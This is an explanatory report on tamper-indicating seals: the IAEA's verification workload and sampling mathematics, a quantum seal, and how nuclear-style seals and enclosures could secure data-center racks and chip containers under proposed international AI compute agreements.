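An active optical seal checks its light for features that an intruder is not supposed to know, such as the sequence of pulses. Williams, Britt and Humble (2015), in *A tamper-indicating quantum seal*, point out that an intruder could in principle measure the light, reproduce it exactly and feed the imitation to the sensor. The seal would then register an unbroken loop while the real fibre was open. The researchers, based at Oak Ridge, built an experiment to remove this weakness.

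One seal uses pairs of entangled photons (single particles of light) instead of ordinary pulses. Entanglement links the polarisations of a pair more closely than is possible for two photons prepared separately. One photon travels through the fibre that secures the object, while its partner stays in a second fibre inside a protected box. When the first photon returns, the two meet at a beam splitter with two exits, and detectors record each photon's exit and polarisation. Quantum mechanics prevents an intruder from copying the travelling photon perfectly, and any substitute he made would not be entangled with the photon in the box.

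The researchers test for this link with a single number:

E = P(different exits) − P(same exit)

Here P(different exits) is the probability that the photons have opposite polarisations and leave by different exits, and P(same exit) is the probability that they have opposite polarisations and leave by the same exit. E is ideally 1 for the entangled pairs that the seal sends out, and cannot exceed ½ for photons without entanglement, however they are prepared. A value reliably above ½ therefore shows that the original photon has come back.

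In the laboratory, ten seconds of measurement was enough to detect false signals with a probability above 0.9999 and a false-alarm probability of one in a billion. A seal that repeated the measurement continuously would make about 3.2 million checks a year and, leaving aside equipment faults, raise a false alarm roughly once in 300 years. However, ten seconds is 80 times the interval between pulses in EOSS.

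The same measurement also detects a detour in the light's path. If the one-way path length changes by more than about 0.3 mm, the photons no longer arrive close enough together and E falls to ½ or below. To route the light around a door undetected, an intruder would have to match the original length to within that distance. This sensitivity could be a nuisance outside the laboratory, because a long fibre also changes length slightly as it warms and cools.

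With a quantum seal, inspectors would still need to inspect the containment, and the inspectorate would also have to protect the box that holds the light source and detectors. The seal would take far more effort than the simple changes in inspection Johnston recommended, but it addresses an attack that better inspection might not reveal. In Gov1's *New nuclear seal of approval emerging*, Humble described the system as moving toward a prototype and said the main technical obstacle was the light source, which nobody could buy off the shelf.

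## How much work does it take to verify seals?

The closer checks that Johnston recommended take inspectors' time. The IAEA regularly sends a core group of about 275 inspectors into the field. They and their colleagues in Vienna verify nearly 30,000 seals a year, according to *Nuclear Verification*, a chapter of the IAEA's annual report for 2022.

### Counting seals

Published figures for seals measure different things. The number issued is how many seals the IAEA hands out in a year, the number installed is how many are in place at one time, and the number verified is how many checks its staff complete in a year. The number verified can exceed the number installed because inspectors may check an electronic seal several times while it stays in place.

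The table's count of 24,800 installed seals has no date, but it probably comes from about 2018. The IAEA summary that gives the count also lists 134 countries with additional protocols, which are agreements that give inspectors wider access. The chart in the IAEA's annual report shows 134 such countries in 2018.

| Period | Number | What the figure counts | Seal types | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
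| Around 2006 | 30,000 a year | Issued | Passive | Sandia's slides |
| Around 2006 | 2,000 a year | Issued | Active | Sandia's slides |
| 2009 | 19,662 | Verified after removal | All | IAEA handbook |
| 2009 | 8,532 | Verified in place | All | IAEA handbook |
| 2011 account | 20,000 a year | Verified | Metal | IAEA handbook |
| 2016 | Over 23,000 | Installed | All | IAEA article |
| 2016 | 16,000 a year | Issued and verified | Metal | IAEA article |
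| About 2018 | 24,800 | Installed | All | IAEA summary |
| 2020 | Over 15,000 a year | Issued and verified | Metal | IAEA call for proposals |
| 2021 | Over 17,000 | Verified | Passive | IAEA article on passive seals |
| 2021 | 27,900 | Verified | All | IAEA article on the FVPS |
| 2023 | 26,000 | Verified | All | IAEA yearly summary |

The IAEA's reported use of passive seals fell by nearly half between 2006 and 2021, probably because the later figure leaves out adhesive seals, which inspectors use for a day at most. Sandia's slides list yearly use of about 18,000 metal seals and 12,000 adhesive ones, which add up to the 2006 total. The 2021 figure comes from an article about coin-sized loop seals.

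Metal seals became less common before the IAEA had a replacement for them. It verified about 20,000 in 2011 and a little over 15,000 in 2020, a drop of roughly a quarter. Verifications of all types of seal fell less, from 28,194 in 2009 to 27,900 in 2021 and 26,000 in 2023.

In 2021, about 10,900 of the checks were on seals not counted as passive. Most were presumably readings of electronic seals. If the IAEA still had about 2,000 of these, its staff read each one five or six times that year on average.

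The IAEA also carried out 3,136 verification visits in 2023 and spent 14,302 days in the field. That is about eight seals per visit and fewer than two per day in the field. Inspectors spend much of that time measuring material and checking records, so these averages do not show how long it takes to verify a seal.

### Where the work goes

The IAEA's descriptions of its seals show which tasks each type involves, but not how long each task takes or how much it costs.

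| Task | Metal cup seal | FVPS | Active seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Thread the wire and snap the case shut | Also take reference photographs | Connect the fibre; set up keys, power and any data link |
| Travel | Visit for every check | Visit for every check | Remote readings can replace some visits |
| Field inspection | Examine container and wire, cut off the seal, fit a new one | Examine container and wire, read the seal | Examine container and fibre attachment, read the log |
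| Headquarters comparison | Every removed seal | Not needed for a routine check | Staff review data instead |
| Records | Kept by hand | Reader collects them | Seal logs events; staff compare them with declarations |
| Batteries | None | In the reader | In the seal and the reader |
| Anomalies | Some appear only in Vienna | Inspector can find them on site | Remote data can reveal them earlier, but equipment faults add more |

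The FVPS saves most of its labour at headquarters. Staff in Vienna had to open and compare 20,000 metal seals a year, or about 80 every working day. Returned seals also need a radiation check. According to the IAEA's 2025 report, a laboratory at headquarters checks items coming back from the field.

The inspector still has to travel to an FVPS, carry a working reader and examine the wire and container. IAEA staff also spent 12 months designing and testing the new seal, during which they assessed thousands of variations, and they then had to connect the system to the agency's other safeguards systems. A member country provided considerable funding and technical support. Enders and colleagues wrote only that checking seals in the field could "potentially reduce costs".

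Active seals can reduce inspectors' travel. In 2023 the IAEA received data remotely from 165 facilities, though these data came from cameras and radiation detectors as well as seals. The IAEA handbook says that the savings are hard to quantify, because remote monitoring is now part of many inspection plans and nobody can isolate its effect.

Maintenance and data review offset some of the saved work. If 2,000 active seals have batteries that last two years, someone has to change the batteries in about 1,000 seals a year, or 400 if the batteries last five years. Each logged opening also needs an explanation, so a storeroom that staff enter every day produces far more records to compare than a cask that stays shut.

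The IAEA has a successor to EOSS, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal (AUAS). It authorised the AUAS in 2022 and expected it to lower the lifetime cost of a seal. By mid-2025 the IAEA had deployed it at eight facilities in four countries and had finished designing a wireless version, which could reduce the work of laying cables.

In some stores, the IAEA can use a laser curtain that detects anyone who enters a defined area, which it describes as an efficient alternative to sealing individual casks. By the end of 2024, it had installed such systems at five facilities in four countries. A curtain reduces the number of devices to check, but if it fails, inspectors may lose continuity of knowledge for every cask behind it.

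### Checking a sample

An inspectorate can also save work by checking only some of its seals. Suppose that N seals are installed, someone has violated r of them, and inspectors check n chosen at random. The probability that the sample contains at least one violated seal is

P = 1 − C(N−r, n)/C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of samples of n seals inspectors could draw from N, and C(N−r, n) is the number of those samples that contain only sound seals. Dividing the second number by the first gives the probability of missing every violated seal. With ten seals, two of them violated and three checked, there are 120 possible samples, of which 56 contain only sound seals. P is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

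If ten of 1,000 seals have been violated, inspectors must check 258 seals, about 26%, for a 95% chance of checking at least one violated seal. If they recognise a violation only half the time when they check a violated seal, they must check about 52% of the seals for a 95% chance of detecting at least one violation.

The share of seals that inspectors must check depends mainly on how many an intruder violates, and very little on the total. To have a 95% chance of catching an intruder who violates ten of 10,000 seals, they need to check about 26%, or almost 2,600. If he violates only one, they must check 95%. If each check detects a violation only half the time, even checking every seal gives them only a 50% chance of catching an intruder who violates one.

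The number of seals a diverter has to violate depends on how much material each container holds. Suppose each holds 2 kg of plutonium. To take 8 kg, which the IAEA counts as a significant quantity, the diverter has to open four containers. If there are 1,000 containers, inspectors would have to check about 53% of them for a 95% chance of checking at least one of the four. If they recognised only half of the violations they saw, checking all 1,000 would give them a 94% chance of detecting at least one.

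Inspectors can draw a new sample at each visit, but they may take too long to find a violation this way. If they check 26% of the seals every three months, they need about ten visits, or two and a half years, to have a 95% chance of finding a single violation. By then, a country could long since have turned the plutonium into weapon components. Sampling therefore suits stores where someone would have to open many containers to steal a useful amount, but it is a poor way to protect a few containers that each hold a lot.

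These figures assume that the intruder cannot deliberately avoid the sampled seals. If inspectors skip casks that are awkward to reach and he opens only those, P is zero however many others they check. Inspectors therefore have to draw the sample at random from all the seals and keep the selection secret until the operator can no longer act on it. The IAEA calls better randomisation, along with advanced technology, key to effective and efficient safeguards, though this refers to its inspections in general. The formula also assumes that evidence of a violation remains until the inspector arrives.

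### What false alarms add

A seal that breaks or malfunctions by itself still needs an investigation. If 10,000 seals each have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, inspectors can expect

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 investigations a year

Ten alarms are few for an agency that makes about 3,000 visits a year, but each investigation may require measuring material again. The work could be considerable if half of the alarms concerned casks of spent fuel that nobody could easily open. A higher rate would soon overwhelm inspectors. Six percent of Sandia's Puck prototypes failed before testing began, and the same rate among 10,000 seals would produce 600 alarms.

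Frequent false alarms also affect how inspectors treat real ones. With ten false alarms a year and one real intrusion in ten years, about 99% of alarms would be false. Inspectors would have good reason to expect an accident each time, and a country that had opened a container could point to many earlier accidents.

The IAEA reported more than 99.9% availability for its electronic seals, cameras and other field systems in the year to June 2025. It defines availability as one minus the number of failures per use, so there was fewer than one failure per 1,000 uses. This is not a yearly false-alarm rate, because a system can fail without raising an alarm and the IAEA may count several uses of one seal in a year.

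A second seal can make false alarms less harmful. In 2016, the IAEA was deploying about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, typically alongside metal cup seals, to improve reliability. If 10,000 containers each had two seals, and each seal had a 0.1% annual false-alarm rate, inspectors would see about 20 false alarms a year. But if accidents affected the two seals independently, both would fail on the same container only about once in a century. In the other cases, the intact seal would still be evidence that nobody had opened the container. The failures would not be independent if, for example, a crane knocked off both seals, so inspectors should attach them at separate points where they can.

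### When a seal is broken or missing

The IAEA resolves a broken seal by verifying the material again, and the amount of work depends on what other evidence remains.

If the broken seal is still there, the inspector can check whether it is the original. If it is missing, she has to rely on a second seal, camera pictures or a new measurement.

An electronic seal records when it was opened, so an inspector can pick out the pictures and declarations from around that time. If a metal cup seal was opened, she knows only that it happened between two inspections and may have to review months of pictures.

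If a new measurement agrees with the records, the inspector can attach a new seal and begin a new period of continuity. She still cannot determine what happened while the container was open, and the measurement may miss a small loss.

A broken seal on the IAEA's own equipment can be harder to deal with. If someone has opened a camera, the inspector can test and replace it, but she cannot redo the past three months of surveillance. Data authentication may show that the stored pictures are unaltered, but not that the camera had a clear view of the room throughout, so she may have to verify everything the camera was monitoring.

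The IAEA can sometimes learn without a seal that its monitoring has stopped. In June 2022 Iran decided to remove all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the agency had installed to verify the 2015 nuclear agreement. The IAEA said that Iran's reduced cooperation, including this decision, seriously affected its verification work under the agreement. During 2022 the Director General sent the Board of Governors and the UN Security Council four quarterly reports on verification in Iran, with 15 updates in between. The work at that stage is diplomatic, and better seals would not have reduced it.

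### Letting the operator attach the seal

If the operator's staff attach a seal, no inspector has to travel to the site to attach it. The IAEA handbook allows the operator or the national authority to attach an EOSS, as long as IAEA inspectors verify the seal before anyone detaches it. In 2016 the IAEA wrote that operators and national authorities could attach or detach active electronic seals, which record these actions.

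Under the handbook's condition, the inspector can still confirm that the seal is genuine, read when its loop was closed, and examine the container before it is opened. To know what was inside when the operator closed the container, she needs either a camera or an earlier measurement followed by continuous monitoring.

Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel would test how much of this work an operator can do. The repository will receive fuel from an encapsulation plant, which encloses it in canisters for burial. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, a study published by Sandia, describes the sealing this would require. Someone would attach a seal to each transport cask before it left the plant, and someone would verify and remove the seal when the cask reached the repository. This would happen roughly once a day for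 several decades.

According to the study, the IAEA lets an operator attach seals or remove them, but not both. If the Swedish operator attached the seals, inspectors would have to be at the repository to verify and remove them. If the operator removed them, inspectors would have to be at the encapsulation plant to attach them. Either way, the IAEA would need a continuous presence at one or both sites.

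A single repository handling one cask a day, with one seal each, would add at most 365 seals a year, about 1.4% of those the IAEA verified in 2023. But keeping an inspector there every day would take up to 365 days in the field, about 2.6% of the IAEA's total field days that year. The burden comes from the daily schedule, which prevents inspectors from checking a large batch of seals in one visit.

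The study therefore considers seals that the operator could attach, verify and remove with the IAEA's approval. Such seals could also reduce inspectors' work elsewhere, according to the study. Inspectors would no longer handle each seal at either end of the journey, so the IAEA would depend entirely on the seal's data and other monitoring to detect a dishonest operator. Johnston and colleagues' warning about dishonest installers would be especially relevant here, because the same people could attach the seal badly and then report that it had passed.

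Sweden and the IAEA have time to work on this. In mid-2025 licensing was still under way, and the IAEA expected construction of the encapsulation plant to start in 2028. Finland's encapsulation plant was nearly complete. In Finland, the IAEA and the European Commission had built a first prototype of a system that automatically analyses monitoring data in near real time.

Fast analysis matters at a repository because nobody can verify a canister again once it is underground. In an ordinary store, inspectors who doubt a seal can go back and measure the fuel. At the repository, they would need to resolve the doubt before the operator buried the canister, even if that meant stopping a process designed to handle one canister a day.

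## Which seals could secure racks and cages in a data center?

Data center staff regularly open the equipment that inspectors would want closed, because computers fail and need repair. An inspectorate that sealed AI hardware could face thousands of legitimate openings a year at one large site, whereas nobody reopens a canister of spent fuel once it is underground.

The hardware stands in racks, which are metal cabinets about two metres tall. Each rack holds a stack of servers that contain the AI chips. The chip designer NVIDIA sells a rack in which 72 chips work as one machine. Some operators also enclose a group of racks in a cage, which has mesh or solid panels and its own door.

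### What proposals for AI agreements ask of seals

The simplest use of seals is to keep counted chips in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that countries declare their data centers and register the chips, and that inspectors check a random sample in person. If someone could remove chips between visits, verification would also require cameras and controls around the building. The paper's list of possible tools includes "tamper-evident seals or packaging on chips".

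*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let large data centers keep their chips on site and in private ownership under monitoring. Inspectors would need a list of the chips to check their counts against. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, adapts the IAEA's itemised list of nuclear material into a confidential inventory of a data center's hardware. She rates the idea's feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such a list. With an inventory, seals could let inspectors rely on a count of chips for longer, as seals already do for measurements of plutonium.

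Seals could also protect the equipment that monitors the chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes placing network taps on the cables that connect groups of AI servers to the rest of the world. A tap copies the data passing through a cable. Someone could evade a tap by running an extra cable around it, so inspectors need to know that nobody has changed the wiring.

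Third, a seal could show that a declared configuration has not changed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a "fixed set", in which each chip may connect only to other chips in the same pod, a group that works together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text answers to users, but it can't carry data fast enough for the chips to take part efficiently in a larger training run. Someone could defeat this limit by adding a fast cable. A seal around the pod could show that nobody had reached its connections. Under the fixed-set proposal, the chips would also detect changes themselves and stop working.

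*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how inspectors might use such evidence. Inspectors would work intensively at first to confirm what hardware a data center contains. They would then return for random checks, to follow up suspicions, and whenever the operator wanted to replace or rearrange equipment. The report also warns that tamper evidence is very hard to achieve against a state with enough time and money.

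In Cankaya's 2026 working draft, cameras, sensors or guards would continuously watch who enters the building, which devices they handle, the cabling of the taps and the outer perimeter. Inspectors would check any seals only occasionally, by random sample. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make hardware that reliably reveals tampering by a highly capable adversary, and notes that a country can rehearse attacks on a replica. Johnston's experiments support this doubt. Here, a seal would mainly reveal intrusions that the cameras and guards had missed, and show inspectors which rack to examine.

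The proposals are not fully independent. Scher, Thiergart and Cankaya all wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, and Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that many of the technologies involved have not yet been built or stress-tested, and it lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the items that still need a design. The proposals call for tamper evidence only in general terms, so the choice between IAEA seals has to rest on how those seals work in nuclear plants.

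### Every side of the rack

A rack usually has removable side panels and front and rear doors, which are often perforated to let air through. Cables enter through the top or from under the floor, and racks with liquid cooling also have pipes. Inspectors would have to examine all of these surfaces and openings as part of the containment.

If an inspector seals the front door of a rack with an open back, a technician can still reach in from behind without breaking the seal. He can unplug network cables, connect new ones and, in some designs, remove components. The rack therefore needs a rear door, and the same seal loop can pass through both doors. Side panels that unlatch and lift off need either bolts that nobody can reach from outside or their own seal.

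Many racks also stand on wheels, so someone could roll one away with every seal undamaged. The IAEA's method for heavy casks would help. If the loop also passes through an anchor in the floor, nobody can move the rack without opening the seal or breaking the anchor.

Even a well-closed enclosure can need many openings. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes a sheet-metal enclosure around eight racks, meant to stop radio and sound from carrying data past the network taps. It needs maintenance doors and openings for air, cooling water and cables, including 64 power cables. Each opening leads through a conduit with at least two right-angle bends. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up through the floor. The cooling water falls through the air inside a transparent tank, so inspectors could see a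 cable hidden in the pipework.

MIRI estimates that the materials for all these defences would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or at most about 0.5% of the price of the eight racks. This excludes guards and inspections. The figure comes from a three-week study and is labelled there as work in progress.

Such an enclosure would also make good containment for seals, since only its doors need to open routinely. The bends in its conduits would keep out a rigid tool, but a thin optical fibre could follow them. MIRI warns that a fibre less than a millimetre thick can hide inside practically any solid object. Inspectors would have to check the conduits separately, because a seal on the door does not cover them.

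A cage has similar gaps on a larger scale. Many data halls have a raised floor, with cables or cold air underneath, and a suspended ceiling. If the cage walls stop at the floor tiles, someone can lift a tile outside the cage and crawl under the wall. The walls therefore have to extend down to the concrete and up to either a cage roof or the structural ceiling. Even then, someone could pass a cable through mesh walls, though the mesh would keep a person out.

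Even perfect containment would not show what the chips compute. A user can start a forbidden training run over the declared network connection without going near the rack. According to Harack and colleagues, even detailed power data cannot yet reliably show what kind of work is running. In Cankaya's system, evidence of what the chips compute comes from the taps, which send inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic. The operator keeps the traffic data, and inspectors later choose random samples for secure on-site computers to check. Seals would show that nobody had rerouted the cables the taps depend on.

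### Matching the seal to the door

Passive seals are poorly suited to a rack that staff open several times a year, because someone has to attach a new seal after every repair. The metal cup seal is the least suitable, because staff may have opened the rack again before the result of the seal's examination arrives from Vienna.

EOSS suits such a rack better because it is reusable. An inspectorate would probably prefer the IAEA's newer electronic seal, the AUAS, but the estimates here use EOSS figures because those are the ones published for batteries and connections.

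| | Metal cup seal | FVPS | COBRA | EOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack opened a few times a year | Poor: one seal per opening, late result | Possible if someone can reseal after each repair | Possible if someone can reseal after each repair | Good |
| Cage opened daily | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Good, if staff explain each entry |
| Log of openings | None | None; reader records inspectors' checks | None | Date and time of each opening and closing |
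| Reader | Comparison in Vienna | Handheld, with camera | Verifier head with camera | Reader on site or remote computer |
| Power at the seal | None | None | None | Batteries or external supply |
| Network connection | None | None | None | Optional |
| Operator's likely concern | Little, beyond the inspector's access | Camera near confidential hardware | Camera near confidential hardware | Foreign electronics, a data link and a record of repairs |

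These ratings are inferences from nuclear use. They also suggest using two types of seal on one rack. Side panels and floor fittings that nobody expects to open could have COBRA seals, whose fibre the inspector can test along its whole length, including behind a panel. EOSS would secure the doors.

Optical loops are more vulnerable in a data center than in a nuclear store, where joining single-mode fibres precisely is specialist work. Data centers are full of these fibres, and operators employ people who join them routinely. An intruder would still have only an eighth of a second between EOSS pulses, but an inspectorate should rely less on the difficulty of joining fibres, especially if someone tries to route the light around a section before cutting it.

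Harack and colleagues argue that most forms of tamper evidence have no effect on the operator's security. That is fair for a passive seal, as long as the operator can control what the reader's camera photographs. An inspectorate could keep the reader on site, in a cabinet that both sides seal, so that no pictures leave without the operator's approval.

A connected EOSS raises more concerns. The Oxford report acknowledges that continuous flows of verification data open new routes for attack. The seals could have their own cables, separate from the servers' network. A link that carries data only outwards would protect the site better, but an EOSS sends its log only on request, so a computer on site would have to collect the logs and pass them on. The operator might also want to delay sending them, because a record of every repair shows competitors how often the hardware fails.

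Radio seals would avoid the extra cables but would conflict with the other defences. The enclosure that MIRI describes contains jammers and sensors that flag unexpected radio signals. A seal transmitting from inside would have to get its signal past the jammers without setting off the sensors.

### A data center with 1,000 racks

A hypothetical site has 1,000 racks of 72 chips each, or 72,000 chips in total, and staff open each rack four times a year. At MIRI's figure of $4 million per rack, the racks would cost $4 billion.

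1,000 racks × 4 openings = 4,000 openings a year, or about 11 a day

The rate of four openings a year is an assumption. If each opening replaced one failed chip, that rate would mean that one chip in 18 failed annually. Harack and colleagues say that AI chips often have problems but do not give a rate. Staff also open racks to fix cables, power supplies and cooling leaks. An inspectorate would need the operator's repair records to replace the assumption with an actual rate.

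With passive seals, the site would use up 4,000 seals a year if one loop secured both doors of each rack, equal to about 15% of the seals the IAEA verified in 2023. Eight openings per rack would double the number to 8,000.

With EOSS, the site would need 1,000 seals, however often staff opened the racks. Each connection can take a chain of up to 32 seals, so the site would need 32 chains. If the batteries last two years, someone would have to change about 500 a year, or two every working day. Racks have electricity nearby, so an external supply could avoid most of this work, with the batteries as a backup.

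The logs would contain 4,000 openings and 4,000 closings a year. Software could match most of them with the operator's declarations. If 1% of the openings did not match, because a technician opened the wrong rack or stayed too long, inspectors would have 40 cases a year to resolve.

The Oxford report suggests that an inspector should oversee hardware replacements, and calls for more research on how much this would slow operators down. If one inspector could attend five or six repairs a day, the site would need two on duty every day of the year, or 730 inspector-days. That is about 5% of the days IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2023. The inspectors would also have to be available when a repair is needed, since any wait keeps expensive machines idle.

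Fewer openings would reduce the burden under any sealing plan. Staff could leave failed chips switched off and repair several in one visit, though the operator would lose computing capacity in the meantime. Harack and colleagues suggest that a pod's own hardware might be able to prove that a dead chip is off, but they expect some operators to want quick replacements. If staff opened each rack only twice a year, the site would have 2,000 openings a year and use half as many passive seals.

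### Rack, row or cage?

If one EOSS fibre runs through the doors of a whole row, each repair to a rack breaks the loop for the entire row. Inspectors then cannot tell from the log whether someone also opened other racks before the loop was closed again.

The table compares four boundaries for the same site. It assumes one EOSS seal per boundary, a one-hour repair for each of the 4,000 openings, and no overlap between repairs. The row of 20 racks and the cage of 100 are illustrative sizes.

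| Boundary | Seals | Chains | Battery changes a year | Openings per seal a year | Hours a year each rack is behind an open seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rack | 1,000 | 32 | 500 | 4 | 4 |
| Eight-rack enclosure | 125 | 4 | About 63 | 32 | 32 |
| Row of 20 racks on one fibre | 50 | 2 | 25 | 80 | 80 |
| Cage of 100 racks | 10 | 1 | 5 | 400 | 400 |

Larger boundaries need less equipment and fewer batteries, but all 4,000 openings must still be explained. They also increase the time in which someone could reach a rack without leaving a record. If each rack has its own seal, this is possible only during that rack's repairs, which take four hours a year. If one seal covers a row of 20 racks, it is possible for 80 hours a year. A single loop through all 1,000 racks would be open for about 11 hours a day, which would make it almost useless.

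Sealing only the cage leaves the largest gap, because the seal's log records 400 entries that the operator has already declared, but not what people touched inside. The real number would be higher, because cleaners, electricians and inspectors also use the door. The cage seal is still useful at night and on days when nobody is supposed to be inside.

Whether to secure a whole cage or something smaller depends on what inspectors want to confirm. If they only need to know that the chips have not left, a cage may be enough, as long as it has few exits and a camera or guard checks what people carry out. Staff could then move servers between racks inside the cage without setting off an alarm. If inspectors need to know that a pod's cables have not changed, they need seals on each rack or on a small enclosure, because a technician inside a cage can add a cable in seconds.

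Similar reasoning applies to network taps. MIRI points out that smaller perimeters leave fewer chips able to communicate unmonitored, but cost more. Cankaya would draw the perimeter around as few as several hundred chips if they only run finished AI models. Eight racks of 72 chips hold 576, so the same enclosure could be the boundary for both taps and seals. For training, the perimeter might have to surround every chip involved, unless the taps can also handle the much faster links between pods. Even inside a perimeter that large, seals on individual racks could help inspectors find a change.

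Cages are also useful in mixed buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asks countries to avoid placing AI chips alongside unrelated computers. It acknowledges that the two often share a site today, and that separating them could be more inconvenient than monitoring a mixed building. A sealed cage around the AI racks would let other customers use the rest of the hall without adding entries to the log.

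For most large sites, the best compromise is probably a closed enclosure around each pod, with an electronic seal on every door and passive seals on the fixed panels. An inspectorate that can afford more seals could add them to individual racks in the most important pods.

### A repair visit

An inspectorate that uses seals and cameras might not need to send an inspector to every repair. The following procedure combines IAEA practice with the requirements of the AI proposals, but no agreement has adopted it.

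In the morning, the operator declares that a technician will replace one server in rack 412 between 14:00 and 15:00, and gives the serial numbers of the old and new servers. Software checks that the old server is on the inventory and that the new one comes from spares that inspectors have already examined.

At 14:04 the technician disconnects the fibre. The seal logs the time and triggers a camera, which takes a picture every second. The operator and the inspectorate have agreed on a camera angle that shows the rack and the technician's trolley but no screens. The pictures show one server leaving the rack and another going in. The technician keeps the old server in a locked store until inspectors have counted it, because a broken chip might be repaired and used in another machine.

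The technician closes both doors and reconnects the fibre at 14:54. The camera has taken 3,000 pictures in the 50 minutes. Inspectorate staff compare the times recorded by the seal with the declaration and review the pictures. On their next visit, inspectors open a random sample of the repaired racks to check the serial numbers and cabling, and examine the seals and doors.

This would be harder with a passive seal. Either an inspector would have to attend, or the operator's staff would have to cut the seal, keep it for examination and attach a new one. But the IAEA lets an operator attach seals or remove them, not both, so an inspector would have to do the other job. If the rack stayed unsealed until the next visit, the camera alone would have to maintain continuity of knowledge.

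A country that wanted to cheat would probably first try to install a modified server or a hidden cable during one of the 4,000 authorised openings a year, rather than defeat the seal. The seal's record would show only a normal repair. The examined stock of spares and the later inspections are therefore at least as important as the seal's resistance to attack.

Inspectors could check a random sample of repairs. By Cankaya's figures, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw if 1% of the items are flawed. At this site, checking 300 of the 4,000 repairs, fewer than one a day, would give the same chance of catching a country that misused 40 of them. The estimate assumes that inspectors find the flaw whenever they check a flawed item, but a hidden device might need a more thorough examination than a visit allows. MIRI considers X-rays and destructive teardowns, but taking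 apart ten racks would affect about $40 million of hardware.

The inspectorate also needs a plan for undeclared openings. Technicians will sometimes catch a fibre with a trolley or open the wrong door. Cankaya recommends first testing the system to learn which false alarms are typical, and agreeing in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of error or malice. For a seal, inspectors could start with the pictures and the building's entry records, then count the chips, examine the cables and finally remove servers for analysis. A trial on working racks would show how often doors, vibration and maintenance cause alarms. MIRI likewise expects countries to want to build and attack a prototype of its enclosure before trusting it.

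Recounting the chips is far easier than measuring spent fuel in a closed cask, because an inspector can open the rack and read the serial numbers. A recount largely makes up for a broken seal if the only concern is missing chips, but it helps much less if the concern is how someone used them. A technician could connect a rack to an undeclared network for three weeks and remove the cable before the inspector arrived. The count would still be correct, and if the traffic had bypassed the taps, inspectors might have no record of what the chips computed.

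## Which seals could secure chip containers and monitoring boxes?

Staff have to open racks for repairs, but crates of unused chips, sealed computing modules and boxes of inspectors' instruments could stay shut for months or years. A good seal on the lid may be enough for a crate, because a thief would have to cut a large hole to take chips out another way. Modules and instrument boxes also need walls that show damage, because an attacker can do harm through a thin drill hole.

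| | Crate of chips | Powered module | Monitoring box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time shut | Days in transit, months or years in storage | Up to about three years | Months, until inspectors service it |
| Who holds it | Carrier or owner | Operator | Operator, although inspectors rely on it |
| Power | None | Constant, with a lot of heat | Constant, with less heat |
| What an undetected opening would allow | Using the chips at an undeclared site | Stealing keys or disabling the module's own monitoring | Falsifying evidence about every chip behind the box |

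The three-year figure for modules comes from *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which assumes that AI chips stay in use for about that long. It argues that this short life helps defenders, because attackers have to start again when a new generation of chips fixes the old weaknesses. But Johnston's team often needed only minutes to devise an attack on a seal, so three years may still give attackers plenty of time.

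### How a whole surface can show damage

*Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes enclosures that range in size from the body of a seal to an entire room.

Some enclosures have optical fibres inside their walls. A drill that cuts a fibre stops the light passing through it, and a sensor at the far end detects the loss. A drill narrower than the gaps between the fibres might miss them all.

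Other enclosures use materials that are hard to repair or copy. Glass and ceramic shatter. Swirled plastic and embedded reflective particles form random patterns that a hole would disturb. Particles work well in something as small as a COBRA seal, but Smartt and Gastelum consider it impractical to check them across a wall or a large cabinet panel.

Anodized aluminium suits larger surfaces. Anodizing uses an electrical or chemical process to form a layer of aluminium oxide on the metal. The layer has a different texture from the metal beneath, so a cut is visible. An intruder who fills a hole with metal also has to restore the oxide. The IAEA coats its equipment cabinets with powder-based paint, which similarly makes repairs easier to see.

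These surfaces need no power, and an inspector can check them by eye. However, she has to see all of them, including the back and underside, and ordinary knocks and scratches can look like tampering.

An operator that owns the container may not let the inspectorate coat or modify it. Inspectors can then examine the existing walls with instruments. An eddy-current probe, like the one the IAEA tested on seal wires, can detect drilling, plugging or re-welding in any wall that conducts electricity. In flash thermography, inspectors briefly heat a surface and use an infrared camera to look for irregularities in how it cools.

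Sensors can also monitor the space inside a box. A crate of chips should stay dark inside, so a light sensor would detect a hole that let light in. An intruder could cover the hole afterwards, so the sensor needs power and a protected log to preserve a record of the breach. The intruder could also work in the dark, so the sensor should be only one of several measures.

### A fabric that locates cuts

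Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Whole Container Seal is a conductive fabric that wraps around an object of almost any shape. Zippers or conductive Velcro join the pieces. Sensors attached to the fabric measure the electrical resistance between different points, and software maps the measurements. A cut forces the current to take a longer path, so resistance rises near the damage. The system can therefore monitor the back and bottom of a container, which inspectors often cannot see.

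In 2014 Smartt and colleagues described a prototype with nine sensors in a three-by-three grid on a sheet about 60 cm square, which allows measurements between 36 pairs of points. A crate 1 m on each side has 6 m² of surface and would need about 150 sensors at the same density. The laboratory was still working out the best spacing.

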